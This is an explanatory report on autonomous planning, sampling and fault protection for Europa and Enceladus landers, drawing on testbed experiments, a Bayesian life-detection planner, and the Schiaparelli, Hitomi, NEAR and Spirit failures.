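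Engineers planning for the Enceladus Orbilander have faced the same issue. Kim, Warner and colleagues (2025) designed software that decides how to use the spacecraft's proposed life-detection instruments, and examined how its performance changes with the rewards they set for different outcomes. Their method reduced errors in identifying samples by nearly 40% compared with the mission's baseline plan. The software works out its decision rules before launch, so people have time to check them and change the rewards.

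A lander can also earn points for work that didn't produce usable evidence. Wang and colleagues distinguish completing an action from obtaining a valid result. For example, a pump may run as commanded without anyone knowing how much liquid it delivered. If the lander's software awards points whenever the instrument finishes its routine, an empty sample cup could count as a sample with no sign of life. The planner might then follow its rule for negative results and move to the next site, abandoning a promising one. A simple remedy is to withhold the points until a separate check, such as a photograph, confirms that the cup wasn't empty.

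A strict priority order has fewer numbers to get wrong, and the team can easily see why one activity came before another. But it can't make a blank much more urgent after a positive result unless the team adds a rule for that. This hardly matters for a rover that gets a new plan every couple of days, because the team can change the order, but a lander in a blackout would have to use the priorities it already had.

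### Rescheduling and choosing goals

In July 2024, Perseverance drilled a core from a Martian rock called Cheyava Falls while its onboard planner was managing the schedule. People had requested the core, which contains potential biosignatures. The planner determined details such as when to wake the rover and heat its equipment.

AutoNav, the rover's self-driving software, works within similar limits. People set the destination, and AutoNav finds a safe path to it. Universe Today's *The Perseverance Rover Reaches Another Milestone* (2026) reports that Perseverance has driven about 90% of its distance using AutoNav, compared with about 5% for the earlier rovers Spirit and Opportunity.

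So a spacecraft can make a great many decisions without choosing any goals. The table shows some steps between the two.

| What the software decides | Example | What people have already decided |
|---|---|---|
| When to do something | Taking a picture sooner because a drive ended early | The picture, its priority and its time window |
| Whether to do it | Adding an optional panorama | Which activities are optional |
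| How much to do | Driving until the battery reaches a set level | The destination and the limits |
| Which target to use | Choosing one of nine places to take a sample | The possible tasks and how to score them |
| What else to do | Requesting another image of an erupting volcano | Which kinds of event deserve another look |

Perseverance's planner has a long record of good results, but that record is evidence mainly for the first three rows. The best flight evidence for the other two comes from AEGIS and Earth Observing-1, where a poor choice did little harm.

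Deciding whether to do something can still affect the science. If the planner keeps leaving out a low-priority measurement, the rover may never make it. The team can spot the omission because it wrote the list and can see which measurements were not made. On Mars, the team can usually request the measurement again with a higher priority, but on Europa it could do so only if the lander still had enough energy.

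The lander's planner would work mostly in the first four rows. It wouldn't invent new kinds of task, but its choice of samples would depend on values that other software calculated from pictures and earlier results. If that software mistook salt crystals for a biosignature, the planner could work correctly and still schedule the lander to study salt, and testing the planner by itself wouldn't reveal the problem.

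Mission designers can let a lander manage the rest of its schedule while people decide about sampling. In one of the test missions that Russino and colleagues describe, the lander stops sampling at certain points until operators on Earth tell it to continue. While it waits, its planner can still manage energy and communication, keep the seismometer running and take panoramas. A single setting removes the stops and lets the lander go through several rounds of sampling alone.

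## Choosing samples and spending them on tests

The risk in letting onboard software choose depends on how far the sample has been processed. Once the lander melts a sample, that material is gone, even if it came from the wrong place. Most earlier steps in sampling are easier to repeat, and the lander can usually take a photograph later if the onboard planner postpones it.

### From picture to instrument

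A Europa lander would start by photographing the nearby ground and turning the pictures into a three-dimensional map. Software would reject places that the arm couldn't reach or dig safely, then rank the rest by expected scientific value and ease of digging. The arm might press a rod into the best candidates to see how hard they were. It would then dig a trench, scoop up some ice, check with a camera that the scoop wasn't empty and tip the ice into an instrument. Finally, the software would choose which tests to run.

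| Step | Repeatable or irreversible | What a mistake costs |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph and map the ground | Repeatable | A little time and energy |
| Reject and rank sites | Repeatable | Nothing until the arm moves |
| Press a rod into the ice | Mostly repeatable | A small hole, or at worst a damaged tool |
| Dig | Irreversible at that spot | The undisturbed ice, and a lot of energy |
| Scoop up ice and check the scoop | Usually repeatable | Another scoop from the same trench |
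| Deliver the ice to an instrument | Irreversible | The sample, and perhaps a clean container |
| Run a test | Irreversible if the test uses up material | Material that other tests needed |

Digging matters more than the table suggests. *Onboard Scheduling and Execution to Address Uncertainty for a Planetary Lander* (Chien, de la Croix and colleagues, 2022) describes the baseline mission as taking all three samples from one target. A poor choice of trench could therefore spoil all three.

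The ground team would have little time to make that choice itself. In the timeline Wagner and colleagues describe, the lander picks a site and digs during its first Europan day, which leaves time for only one exchange with Earth, while the Phoenix lander on Mars had several. They therefore want the team to validate the lander's choices instead of making them. One exchange is enough for that if the lander sends its ranked list with pictures and the team can pick a different site.

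The JPL team was also comparing missions in which people check every sample, only the first, or none. Checking only the first looks like a good compromise, because it lets people judge the trench before the lander takes all its samples from it.

### Tests on the Matanuska Glacier

In July 2022, JPL took a prototype lander with four legs, two arms and stereo cameras to Alaska's Matanuska Glacier. *Demonstration of Autonomous Sampling Techniques in an Icy Moon Terrestrial Analog* (Bowkett, Kim and colleagues, 2023) reports that the software found possible sites, judged whether the arm could sample them and dug up surface material without supervision. It also tried to prevent tool faults and responded to those that occurred.

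The team published a fuller account in *Science Robotics* in May 2025. The Debrief's *NASA Field Tests New Robot That Could Search Jupiter’s Moon Europa* reports that the prototype collected samples from several sites with different slopes, ice depths and amounts of gravel across the field and laboratory tests. Astrobiology describes the Alaska work as end-to-end sampling. Neither source gives a success rate or lists the failures.

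In any case, a short field campaign couldn't have shown that failures are rare. Even ten successes in ten attempts would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate as high as 26%. At that rate, a lander would collect three samples without a failed attempt only about 40% of the time, though it could retry after many of the failures.

Digging would also be different on Europa than on the glacier. The glacier's ice is much warmer and softer than Europa's ice at −180°C. Europa's gravity is about 13% of Earth's, so an arm that pushed down hard could lift the lander off the ground.

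### NASA's two testbeds

JPL built the Ocean Worlds Lander Autonomy Testbed (OWLAT) partly to reproduce the effects of weak gravity. It has a seven-jointed arm on a platform that can move and tilt in every direction. When the arm touches the ground, sensors measure the forces, and a computer calculates how a lander would move on an icy moon and moves the platform to match. *Learning and Autonomy for Extraterrestrial Terrain Sampling* (Thangeda, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) reports that this loop runs 500 times a second and can show when a lander's legs would leave the surface of Enceladus.

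The arm works over about a square metre of ground. Loose quartz sand stands in for ice grains that have fallen from a plume, and a harder material developed to imitate comets stands in for solid ice.

*Towards Autonomous Surface Missions on Ocean Worlds* (Cowing, 2024) reproduces NASA's description of OceanWATERS, a simulation of a Europa lander from NASA's Ames Research Center. Users can choose the terrain, freeze a joint in the arm or overheat the battery, and some parts fail automatically if the software being tested overworks them. OceanWATERS simulates the energy used by sample analysis and communication with Earth, but not the analysis or communication itself, so it can test whether software collects a sample but not whether the sample was worth collecting.

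The two testbeds accept the same commands, so researchers can find basic mistakes in simulation before they risk a real arm. Six research teams used OceanWATERS, and three of them also used OWLAT.

Thangeda and colleagues used OWLAT to test whether software could learn from a bad scoop. Their model uses a colour image of a small patch of ground, the patch's measured shape and the planned movement to predict how much material a scoop will collect. They had trained it on materials such as sand, gravel, corn kernels and crumpled paper. JPL then supplied two unfamiliar materials for the test, a very fine sand and a comet-like material too hard to scoop.

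The software scores a spot higher when its prediction there is more uncertain. In a hypothetical example, it predicts 20 cubic centimetres at one spot, give or take 2, and 15 at another, give or take 10. If the score is the prediction plus the uncertainty, the first spot scores 22 and the second scores 25, so the software prefers the second. After each attempt, the software compares the amount collected with its prediction and adjusts its predictions for other spots. Larson reports that after the first attempt, the arm moved to the finer material and scooped it successfully, without retraining on JPL's materials.

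This approach works well for scooping because an empty scoop uses only a little time and energy. It would be a poor way to learn which samples to put into an oven. The software's objective was also to collect a large volume, which people measured by hand after each scoop, and it had no information about whether the material was scientifically interesting.

### Foundation models and a faulty wrist

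The control system in *AI Space Cortex* chooses where to scoop using two foundation models, which are trained on such broad data that they can do tasks they weren't specifically trained for. Meta's Segment Anything Model divides a camera image into separate objects, sometimes hundreds of them. Simple filters remove those that are the wrong size, out of reach or part of the lander. OpenAI's GPT-4o then scores the remaining sites from 1 to 10 and writes a reason for each score. Operators can change its priorities in ordinary language, for example by asking it to be careful with the scoop early in the mission.

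In a complete sampling run on OWLAT, GPT-4o gave one site a score of 8, rated two others as possible and gave three a score of 3 or less. The arm then tested the ground with a pointed rod. The rod sank 6.7 centimetres at one site and less than 2 millimetres everywhere else, so at least two of the three sites GPT-4o considered usable were too hard to scoop. The arm scooped material from the soft site and delivered it to a container. The run took 8 minutes and 40 seconds, including nearly four minutes of testing the ground.

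The rod checked hardness well, but nothing in the experiment checked GPT-4o's scientific judgement. In one sample explanation in the paper, GPT-4o recommends a site for "possible hydrated minerals", which a colour photograph can't confirm. The researchers acknowledge that GPT-4o infers likely value from its training and doesn't classify minerals by their physical properties. It chose similar sites in repeated trials, but the researchers gave no success rate. They ran GPT-4o over the internet, whereas a lander would need a model that fits on its own computer.

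The same system did better with a problem it could measure. The researchers turned the arm's wrist by 30 degrees while its position sensor kept reporting the old angle. A program called MONSID found the mismatch by comparing the arm's readings with a model of how the arm should move, and the controller stopped the arm. The system then moved the arm through 38 positions, tracked printed markers on the scoop with a camera and estimated the error at about 33 degrees. That was close enough for the arm to finish collecting and delivering its sample.

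The recalibration took 31 minutes, whereas a lander in a blackout might wait more than 42 hours for help. In about ten calibration trials, the estimates were 90% to 98% accurate. But a person had to send one command during the main test to make the fault visible, and the researchers tested only one kind of fault, false joint positions. The repair also depends on a working camera and visible markers, so it wouldn't help with every arm fault.

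### Choosing tests for a sample

The Enceladus Orbilander would have six life-detection instruments. In the simulations in *Adaptive Science Operations in Deep Space Missions Using Offline Belief State Planning* (Kim, Warner and colleagues, 2025), the nanopore sequencer uses 89% of a full sample chamber and the microscope uses 1%. Running the sequencer first would leave slightly too little for the other five instruments.

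Some of the Orbilander's samples may not last long. Kim and colleagues cite evidence that cell membranes can degrade within hours or days of collection. This makes the choice of tests more urgent, even though the mission would have plenty of time for its science.

Their planner treats the choice as a partially observable Markov decision process, a mathematical model of a series of decisions in which some important fact is hidden and each action may provide a clue to it. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current situation and action, not on how the situation arose.

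| Part of the process | In the Orbilander planner |
|---|---|
| States | How much sample is available, which is known, and whether it contains life, which is hidden |
| Actions | Run one of six instruments, collect more sample, declare that there is life, or declare that there isn't |
| Observations | Ten kinds of measurement, including cell membranes, amino acids and salinity |
| Rewards | A penalty for a wrong declaration, and smaller penalties for using up sample |

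The planner's "belief" is its estimate of the probability that the sample contains life. It updates this after each measurement using Bayes' rule. For a positive result, the rule is:

new belief = (b × t) / (b × t + (1 − b) × f)

Here b is the belief before the test, t is the chance of a positive result if the sample contains life, and f is the chance of a positive result if it doesn't.

Suppose the initial belief that a sample contains life (b) is 1%, and a test comes back positive for 80% of samples with life (t) and 5% of samples without it (f). These numbers are invented. Out of 10,000 samples, 100 contain life and 80 of those test positive. Of the 9,900 without life, 495 also test positive. A positive result therefore raises the belief from 1% to 80 / 575, or about 14%. If a second kind of test has a t of 70% and an f of 2%, a positive result from that test raises it further, to about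 85%.

The second step assumes that the two tests fail for unrelated reasons. Kim and colleagues use a Bayesian network, a map of which measurements depend on which others, to avoid counting related clues twice, for example by linking acidity to amino acids. But in this network, the strongest signs of life, such as cell membranes and amino acids, depend only on whether the sample contains life. If contamination from Earth produced several of them at once, the planner would treat them as separate pieces of evidence.

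### What the planner tries to avoid

The rewards depend on a setting λ (lambda) between 0 and 1. The penalty for a wrong declaration is λ, and there is no penalty for a correct one. Running an instrument carries a penalty of (1 − λ) times the share of the sample chamber it uses.

When λ is 0.72, the penalty is 0.72 for a wrong declaration, 0.25 for using the nanopore sequencer and 0.003 for using the microscope. The sequencer is therefore worth running only if it lowers the chance of a wrong declaration by at least 35 percentage points. When λ is 0.935, a reduction of about 6 points is enough.

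Before launch, the software stores the best action for each combination of belief and sample volume in a table, so the spacecraft only has to look it up.

Kim and colleagues compared this method with the Orbilander's baseline plan, which is to fill the chamber, run all six instruments, and make a declaration if the belief is high or low enough. The table gives the error rates in simulations with slow and fast collection of plume material.

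| Method | Missed life, slow | False alarms, slow | Missed life, fast | False alarms, fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner, λ = 0.72 | 31.7% | 31.9% | 12.9% | 18.6% |
| Planner, λ = 0.935 | 59.4% | 59.3% | 17.5% | 17.0% |
| Baseline plan | 72.4% | 68.9% | 42.1% | 43.3% |

The reported improvement of nearly 40% is in percentage points. When collection was slow, the better planner cut both kinds of error by more than half.

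The baseline did so badly with slow collection that its figures need an explanation. A coin toss would have been wrong only 50% of the time, and reversing every baseline verdict would have missed life in 27.6% of cases and raised false alarms in 31.1%, slightly better than the planner. Perhaps the simulation counted runs that ended without a verdict as errors. That would fit the large improvements in the baseline and the more cautious planner when samples arrived faster. Kim and colleagues blame the baseline's rigid sequence for missed opportunities. Whatever the cause, the comparison is better evidence that using a scarce sample flexibly helps than that the planner can reliably recognize life, since an error rate above 30% would be far too high for that.

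The planner made the fewest errors with λ at 0.72, but many scientists would dislike how often it made a declaration after few measurements, even with plenty of sample left. With λ at 0.935, it gathered more evidence but made many more errors when collection was slow.

### How much the assumptions matter

Nobody knows how likely a sample from Enceladus is to contain life, or exactly how often non-living chemistry there would imitate it. Kim and colleagues varied the rewards and the collection rate but not these probabilities. The next table uses the formula for updating the belief to show how much they matter. It gives the belief that a sample contains life after one positive result from a test that detects life in 80% of the samples that contain it.

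| Assumed chance of life before the test | 1% false positives | 5% false positives | 10% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 64% | 47% |
| 1% | 45% | 14% | 7% |
| 0.1% | 7% | 2% | 0.8% |

The same reading can leave the estimated probability anywhere from under 1% to 90%. More tests would narrow that range, but only if the assumed error rates were about right.

The assumed chance of life can also determine whether the planner tests anything. With λ at 0.72, the smallest penalty for running an instrument is 0.0028. If the planner assumes that fewer than about one sample in 260 contains life, declaring "no life" immediately has a lower expected penalty, so the planner would do best to declare every sample lifeless without testing it.

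A larger penalty for missing life would help. The current rewards penalize both kinds of error equally, and Kim and colleagues note that treating them differently would require another setting. Before launch, the team could also vary the assumed probabilities and look for tables of actions that work reasonably well across the range.

### Why scientists should make the claim

A false positive is a result that indicates life where there is none. Contamination from Earth can cause one, as can non-living chemistry that produces molecules we associate with organisms. A false negative is a failure to detect life that is present. This can happen if the sample is too small, the organisms are too rare or damaged, or the instrument tests for the wrong kind of chemistry.

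Software can respond usefully to a possible biosignature without deciding which of these has happened. In the earlier example, a belief of 14% is high enough to justify a second test but far too low to justify announcing a discovery. A lander could also check the result by taking another sample from the same place, as Chien and colleagues suggest. Wagner and colleagues want the lander to determine whether it has found a biosignature, but it needs that judgement only to plan its next steps.

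Scientists on Earth can decide later whether to claim a discovery of life. A cell membrane may degrade while the ground team discusses what to test next, but announcing a discovery a year later would change nothing on Enceladus. Scientists can also interpret the same measurements using different assumptions, and a verdict from the spacecraft would hide their disagreement. For example, after one positive result from a test with a 5% false positive rate, someone who initially put the probability of life at 10% would raise it to 64%, while someone who started at 0.1% would raise it to only 2%.

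Declaring "no life" may be more dangerous than declaring "life", because a false negative could lead the probe to stop testing or discard the sample, while a false positive attracts scrutiny. It would be safer to replace both declarations with practical instructions, such as "repeat the test" or "stop and keep the remaining material". The probe should then send its measurements, a list of the tests it skipped and the assumptions behind its choices, as far as the downlink allows.

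### Where a probe may dig or melt

Earth microbes on a probe could produce a false positive, and they could also contaminate Europa permanently. The Committee on Space Research (COSPAR), which sets international planetary-protection guidelines, limits the chance that a mission will contaminate Europa's ocean to less than 1 in 10,000. When the risk is small, a simplified estimate is:

risk = number of surviving microbes × chance that each one reaches the ocean alive

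Suppose 10 microbes survive on a lander, and each has a 1 in 200,000 chance of reaching the ocean alive. The risk is 1 in 20,000, half the limit. If the lander instead digs into a fracture that makes the journey ten times more likely, the risk rises to 1 in 2,000, which is five times the limit. (These numbers are invented.)

The places best connected to the ocean may also be the best places to look for life, so planning software that scores sites by scientific value would tend to favour them. Avoiding contamination should therefore be a fixed restriction on where the software may send the probe, since a promising enough site could outweigh a penalty in the scoring. For a lander with a short arm, people would settle most of this when they chose the landing area. Small differences between digging spots within reach would probably matter much less, unless one was an open crack.

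A cryobot meant to reach the ocean would face a much stricter requirement. Any microbes it carried would almost certainly reach the ocean too, so no more than about one such probe in 10,000 could carry even a single living microbe. Choosing a different route through the ice would hardly help, so almost all of the protection would have to come from sterilizing the probe before launch.

A probe meant to stay in the ice would have more room for error, but it could hit an unexpected pocket of liquid water. Its software would need a rule for turning away or stopping, and the heat source might make stopping difficult. *Microbial Morphology and Motility as Biosignatures for Outer Planet Missions* describes IceMole, a steerable melting probe that has sampled glaciers on Earth without contaminating them. That supports the basic method, although a few glacier tests can't establish a risk as low as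 1 in 10,000. The team would have to clean the probe well enough for the riskiest route its software was allowed to take, even if the software chose that route by mistake.

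## Errors that Earth cannot correct in time

A lander that melts the wrong piece of ice wastes a sample but still works, whereas a wrong response to a fault can destroy the spacecraft, sometimes within minutes. Official inquiries have reconstructed several such failures in detail. They involved steering and memory, not scientific choices, but they are the best evidence of what happens when onboard software goes wrong and controllers on Earth don't step in.

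### Detect, isolate, respond, call Earth

Two of these inquiries also show how fault protection normally works. Hoffman, Ebert and colleagues (1999), in *The NEAR Rendezvous Burn Anomaly of December 1998*, describe NASA's Near Earth Asteroid Rendezvous spacecraft (NEAR). JAXA's *Hitomi Experience Report* (2016) covers an X-ray satellite that Japan's space agency lost that year. Fault protection usually has four steps:

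1. The software detects a fault by comparing measurements with limits. One odd reading may be noise, so NEAR averaged four accelerometer readings, taken a hundredth of a second apart, before checking them against its limit.
2. It isolates the fault by working out which part is responsible. This is hard when two sensors disagree, because either could be wrong. Hitomi's emergency mode avoided the question by switching to the backup sun sensor, gyroscopes, computer and thrusters all at once.
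3. It responds, usually with the mildest measure first. NEAR would turn its solar panels to the Sun and its antenna to Earth. If the panels were still more than 8 degrees off after 300 seconds, it would stop trying to face Earth and concentrate on the Sun.
4. It calls Earth and waits. In its lowest safe mode, NEAR turned once every three hours, which swept its antenna past Earth so that the ground team could pick up the signal.

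Stopping to wait for instructions from Earth works well on a long cruise. A solar-powered spacecraft facing the Sun can wait for weeks, and a three-day stop would take up only about 0.15% of Europa Clipper's five-and-a-half-year trip to Jupiter. The main exception is a spacecraft that must run its engine almost continuously. Dawn lost four days of thrust and was delayed by 26 days, and *Advancing the Scientific Frontier with Increasingly Autonomous Systems* cites a projection that losing seven days could have caused a delay of about 50 days.

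A battery-powered lander cannot wait safely for long in any state, and spending one blackout in safe mode would use up about 6% of a 30-day mission.

During a landing, or a burn to enter orbit, stopping may be the worst thing a spacecraft can do. If Clipper's engine shut down early at Jupiter and stayed off, the spacecraft could fly past the planet. For these minutes or hours, engineers usually turn off some of the responses that would stop the spacecraft, or have the software switch to backup equipment and resume. NASA's Viking orbiters, launched in the 1970s, could already retry critical command sequences. The danger of continuing is that the software may act on false information.

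### Schiaparelli, 2016

Schiaparelli, a European Space Agency (ESA) test lander, crashed on Mars on 19 October 2016. The inquiry report, *EXOMARS 2016* (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017), traces the crash to about a second of violent swinging.

Schiaparelli's parachute opened at an altitude of 12 kilometres and a speed of 1,730 kilometres per hour, according to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation makes progress* (2016). As the parachute filled, the lander swung back and forth about two and a half times a second, faster than its gyroscopes could measure. The gyroscope unit correctly flagged that it had reached its maximum.

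While the flag was up, the navigation software added up the rotation as if the lander were turning steadily at the maximum rate. The flag stayed up too long, so the calculated orientation was about 165 degrees wrong. The lander was soon hanging steadily under its parachute, but the software's calculation had it almost upside down.

Nothing went visibly wrong for almost a minute. Then the radar switched on and began measuring the distance to the ground, also correctly. To get the altitude, the software used the lander's calculated tilt:

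altitude = radar distance × cos(tilt)

A radar distance of 4 kilometres gives an altitude of 4 kilometres if there is almost no tilt, but a tilt of 165 degrees gives −3.9 kilometres, which is underground.

The software detected that the radar and the gyroscopes disagreed, but the designers had considered only a faulty radar, not a wrong orientation. They had also reasoned that the lander couldn't land without the radar, so after five seconds of disagreement the software used the radar data anyway and combined them with the false tilt.

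Since the calculated altitude was below the limit for releasing the parachute, the lander released it. The thrusters fired and would shut down once the lander's remaining energy was low enough. For each kilogram, that energy is:

energy = g × altitude + speed² / 2

At an assumed speed of 100 metres per second, Schiaparelli's kinetic energy is 5,000 joules per kilogram. Martian gravity is about 3.7 metres per second squared, so an altitude of −3,700 metres gives a potential energy of about −13,700 joules per kilogram. The total is far below zero, so the thrusters shut down as soon as the software allowed, after 3 seconds instead of the intended 30, according to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed*. Schiaparelli switched on its surface instruments as it fell the remaining 3.7 kilometres, and it hit the ground at about 540 kilometres per hour.

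The errors were in the assumptions and the testing. The sensors worked, and the software followed its specification. The parachute model left out much of the swinging that NASA had seen in its own tests and flights. Engineers expected the gyroscope flag to last 15 milliseconds, but nobody had measured it when they accepted the unit. Tolker-Nielsen says the landing would probably have succeeded if the flag had lasted only that long.

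A simple check might also have saved Schiaparelli. The inquiry board recommends testing whether the altitude is negative and whether it has jumped from 3.7 kilometres to below ground in one second. The radar echoes were evidence that the lander was the right way up. The board believed it might still have landed with its existing equipment if the software had included a backup method for using the radar.

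### Hitomi, 2016

Hitomi also calculated its orientation wrongly, but it was in orbit around Earth and its failure took hours.

The satellite tracked its rotation with gyroscopes and corrected their readings with a star tracker, a camera that recognizes star patterns. Gyroscopes drift slightly, so the software kept an estimate of the drift and subtracted it. After each large turn, the estimate rose briefly until new star readings brought it down. The designers had accepted this because it let the satellite start observing sooner.

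On 26 March 2016, the star tracker dropped out just after such a turn. The drift estimate stuck at 21.7 degrees per hour, so the software calculated that the satellite was rotating when it was not. The software tried to cancel this rotation with the reaction wheels, spinning wheels that turn a spacecraft, and so made the satellite rotate.

The star tracker recovered about four minutes later. The software rejected star readings as errors if they differed from the calculated orientation by more than 1 degree, and at 21.7 degrees per hour the difference had passed that limit in less than three minutes. The software therefore rejected the tracker's readings from then on, although they were correct and the calculated orientation was wrong.

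A sun sensor could have shown that the solar panels were turning away from the Sun, but the designers had left it out of the check. Its accurate range was 20 degrees, while normal observing could take the satellite up to 30 degrees from the Sun, so using it might have triggered safe mode needlessly and interrupted observations.

For nearly six hours, the wheels stored more and more momentum. When they reached their limit, the software switched to an emergency mode that used thrusters to stop the rotation. The thruster settings were wrong, and the thrusters made the satellite spin faster until its solar panels and an extended boom broke off. (This last stage happened out of contact, so JAXA reconstructed it from simulations and telescope observations of the debris.)

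The wrong settings had come from Earth four weeks earlier. An operator had copied numbers from one program into another but had not changed the negative ones to positive, which the second program required. The operator was doing the job for the first time, there was no manual, and nobody ran the simulation that should have caught the mistake.

Faster communication wouldn't have helped by itself. Ground stations in Spain and Australia contacted Hitomi three times during those six hours, and each time the data showed an abnormal orientation. The project had decided not to build automatic detection of rejected star readings because people could watch for them, but it hadn't explained clearly enough how to do so. Resetting the orientation software in time might have saved the satellite, but ordering it into the thruster-based emergency mode would probably have destroyed it sooner.

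### NEAR, 1998

Unlike Schiaparelli, which carried on when its data made no sense, NEAR stopped an engine burn when nothing was wrong. On 20 December 1998, the spacecraft, which NASA later renamed NEAR Shoemaker, started a 15-minute burn to match speeds with the asteroid Eros. The engine's normal starting jolt pushed it sideways at more than 0.15 metres per second squared, above the safety limit of 0.10, so the software stopped the burn within a fraction of a second.

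The engine had fired only once before, in July 1997, and the data from that burn showed a similar jolt. Nobody recognized its importance.

Aborting the burn delayed NEAR's mission, and a second error made the problem worse. The abort script lacked a command to switch steering from the thrusters to the reaction wheels, so the thrusters began turning the spacecraft back towards the Sun. The script then cut the thrusters' power. The wheels couldn't stop the turn in time, and NEAR rotated past its Sun-facing position. The ground team lost the spacecraft's signal 37 seconds after the abort.

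Over the next eight and a half hours, NEAR fired its thrusters thousands of times to remove the unwanted momentum. When firing went on too long, the fault protection switched to the backup steering computer and then back again. It did this five times before reaching a built-in limit. During this switching, about an hour after the abort, a low battery shut off the data recorder and erased the details. When contact returned after 27 hours, NEAR had lost 29 kilograms of fuel.

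Hoffman and colleagues ran 128 simulations and could explain roughly the first 47 minutes, but they never fully explained why the spacecraft took so long to settle. They found several software errors but no evidence of a hardware failure or a radiation hit.

The first errors were a badly chosen limit and an untested script. No message from Earth could have prevented the abort, because signals took almost 21 minutes each way. But with a working radio link, a reply sent immediately would have reached NEAR after 41 minutes, shortly after the first attempt to shed momentum. NEAR probably burned most of the lost fuel after that, so even a slow human response could have saved some of it.

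NEAR fared better than Hitomi. Its fault protection kept the battery from draining completely, and the spacecraft eventually stabilized itself facing the Sun. The team carried out a replacement burn two weeks after the abort. NEAR reached Eros 13 months late and studied it from orbit for a year (Santo, 2002, *NEAR Spacecraft Flight System Performance*).

### Spirit, 2004

The Mars rover Spirit stopped communicating normally on 21 January 2004, less than three weeks after landing. It stored data in flash memory, which keeps its contents when the power is off, and its software kept a list of the stored files in working memory. After months of flight and weeks on Mars, the list had grown too long to fit.

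Spirit's software failed and restarted the computer, which is a sensible response to many faults. But the computer loaded the same list after each restart, and the software failed again. The rover restarted dozens of times and stayed on at night when it should have been shut down, which drained its battery.

Spirit's ground team worked out from very little data that flash memory was probably involved. They commanded the computer to start without it, deleted files and later reformatted the memory. The rover was back at work in early February and kept operating for years.

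Ground tests hadn't run long enough, with enough files, to reveal the fault. People could repair it because they could still communicate with the rover, the engineers had provided a way to start it without flash memory, and solar panels recharged the battery. A Europa lander caught in the same loop at the start of a blackout might draw its average 83 watts for 42 hours, using about 6% of its battery, before anyone could respond. It would be better for the software to count its restarts and start without flash memory after the third or fourth.

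### How much time people had

| Spacecraft | Time from first error to lasting damage | Round trip for a signal | What people on Earth could have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schiaparelli | About 90 seconds | More than 6 minutes | Nothing |
| Hitomi | About six hours | A fraction of a second | Reset the software, if they had recognized the problem |
| NEAR | Under an hour for the first fuel losses, hours for most of them | 41 minutes | Perhaps saved fuel, if the radio link had held |
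| Spirit | None occurred | More than 6 minutes | Repaired it, as they did |

Blackouts limit Earth's ability to correct errors more than signal delay does. Europa's 70-minute round trip would be too long for controllers to correct a failure like Schiaparelli's, but short enough for one like Hitomi's and for part of one like NEAR's. A 42-hour blackout would be too long for all three. A lander therefore needs to handle slow failures as well as fast ones on its own, at least while Earth is out of view.

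### What conventional failures can tell us

All four spacecraft ran conventional programs, so these cases can't show how often a learned model would fail. They can't give a failure rate for conventional software either, because they are famous for going wrong, while thousands of safe-mode entries and successful burns attracted no inquiry.

On Schiaparelli and Hitomi, an error spread because later decisions followed correctly from a false estimate of orientation. An onboard planner or learned model that used the same estimate would have made the same kind of mistake, however well it otherwise worked.

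The NEAR and Hitomi failures also show that a backup helps only if it fails for different reasons than the main system. NEAR kept switching between two steering computers that ran the same software. Hitomi's sun sensor was independent of the false estimate, but the software didn't use it to check for the problem. For a lander, a photograph of the scoop is a better check on whether it is full than a second calculation from the arm's position.

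On each of these spacecraft, some equipment behaved in a way its designers hadn't expected. At a new world, the surroundings can surprise them too. *Planetary Exploration 3.0* (Ono, Selva and colleagues, 2026) gives several examples. The asteroid Bennu was so rocky that NASA's OSIRIS-REx team replaced its planned laser navigation with a camera-based method. A heat probe on the InSight lander couldn't dig deep enough into Martian soil, probably because the soil was too loose. Perseverance's first rock core crumbled to powder. People had time to study these problems, but InSight's probe still never reached its planned depth.

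### What learned models add

Conventional software can lack a suitable response when it meets a situation for which nobody wrote a rule. A learned model produces an answer for any input of the right format, even one unlike anything in its training data, and may assign that answer a very high probability.

Suppose a lander's model estimates whether ground is soft enough to dig, using a single measure of texture, x. In the training images, x ran from 1 to 9, and ground above 5 was usually soft. The model has learned this formula:

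probability of soft ground = 1 / (1 + e^(−2(x − 5)))

At x = 6, the probability is 88%. At x = 9, it is 99.97%. If the lander then photographs a kind of ice with an x of 20, the formula gives a probability that is 100% to more than ten decimal places. The model is most certain about the ground it has the least information about. (The numbers are invented, but the formula is a standard one.)

Not all learned models do this. A random forest, like the one HELM uses to spot swimming microbes, would give roughly the same answer when x is 20 as when x is 9. That answer is less extreme, but it gives no more warning that the input is unfamiliar. The lander could ignore the model when x is outside the range from 1 to 9, which would catch this example. That check would miss unfamiliar ice that happened to have an x of 6, just as the novelty detectors in the Clipper tests missed ulexite because it resembled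 ordinary ice.

Such a mistake may also set off no alarm. A program can test for a negative altitude because it is physically impossible, but "this ice is soft" or "this image shows no plume" can be wrong and still physically plausible, so a similar test would not catch it. Fault protection monitors things like voltage, temperature and rotation, which can all be normal while a model misclassifies every image. The spacecraft's telemetry would show no fault, and any data the model had rejected could be lost without anyone noticing.

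Some mistakes become clear when the spacecraft acts. On NASA's testbed, GPT-4o rated a patch of ground as usable, but a test with a pointed rod showed that it was too hard to scoop. An empty scoop would also show a mistake. But if a model wrongly gives an image a low score and nobody sees the image, the mistake goes undetected. Decisions that no later measurement can check need the most caution, even if each one looks minor.

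The third problem is that a model's errors tend to repeat. If a model wrongly rejects one patch of dark, salty ice, it will probably reject the next one for the same reason. For example, a model might choose a worthless sample 20% of the time on a lander that takes three samples.

| Type of error | Average number of worthless samples | Chance that all three are worthless |
|---|---|---|
| Each mistake has a separate cause | 0.6 | 0.8% |
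| All mistakes have the same cause | 0.6 | 20% |

The model is equally accurate in both cases, yet the risk of getting nothing is 25 times higher in the second. Running the model again, or on a backup computer, would not reduce that risk. Human teams also have shared biases, but scientists can argue, and one of them may ask for a sample the others would have skipped. A lander can get some of the same benefit from a rule that at least one sample must come from a site the model ranked low.

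*Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020) notes that evidence of safety holds only for the conditions and faults that people assumed when they gathered it. A model's excellent record on glacier ice is therefore evidence only about glacier ice. Schiaparelli's parachute simulations had the same limitation, so it isn't unique to learned models, but an engineer can at least read the assumption in a written rule.

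### Radiation and memory

Radiation around Jupiter may also put a probe's software into a state its engineers did not intend. It sent NASA's Galileo spacecraft into safe mode several times while Galileo was exploring the planet and its moons, and Clipper will probably face similar resets, according to the 2020 white paper on autonomous systems.

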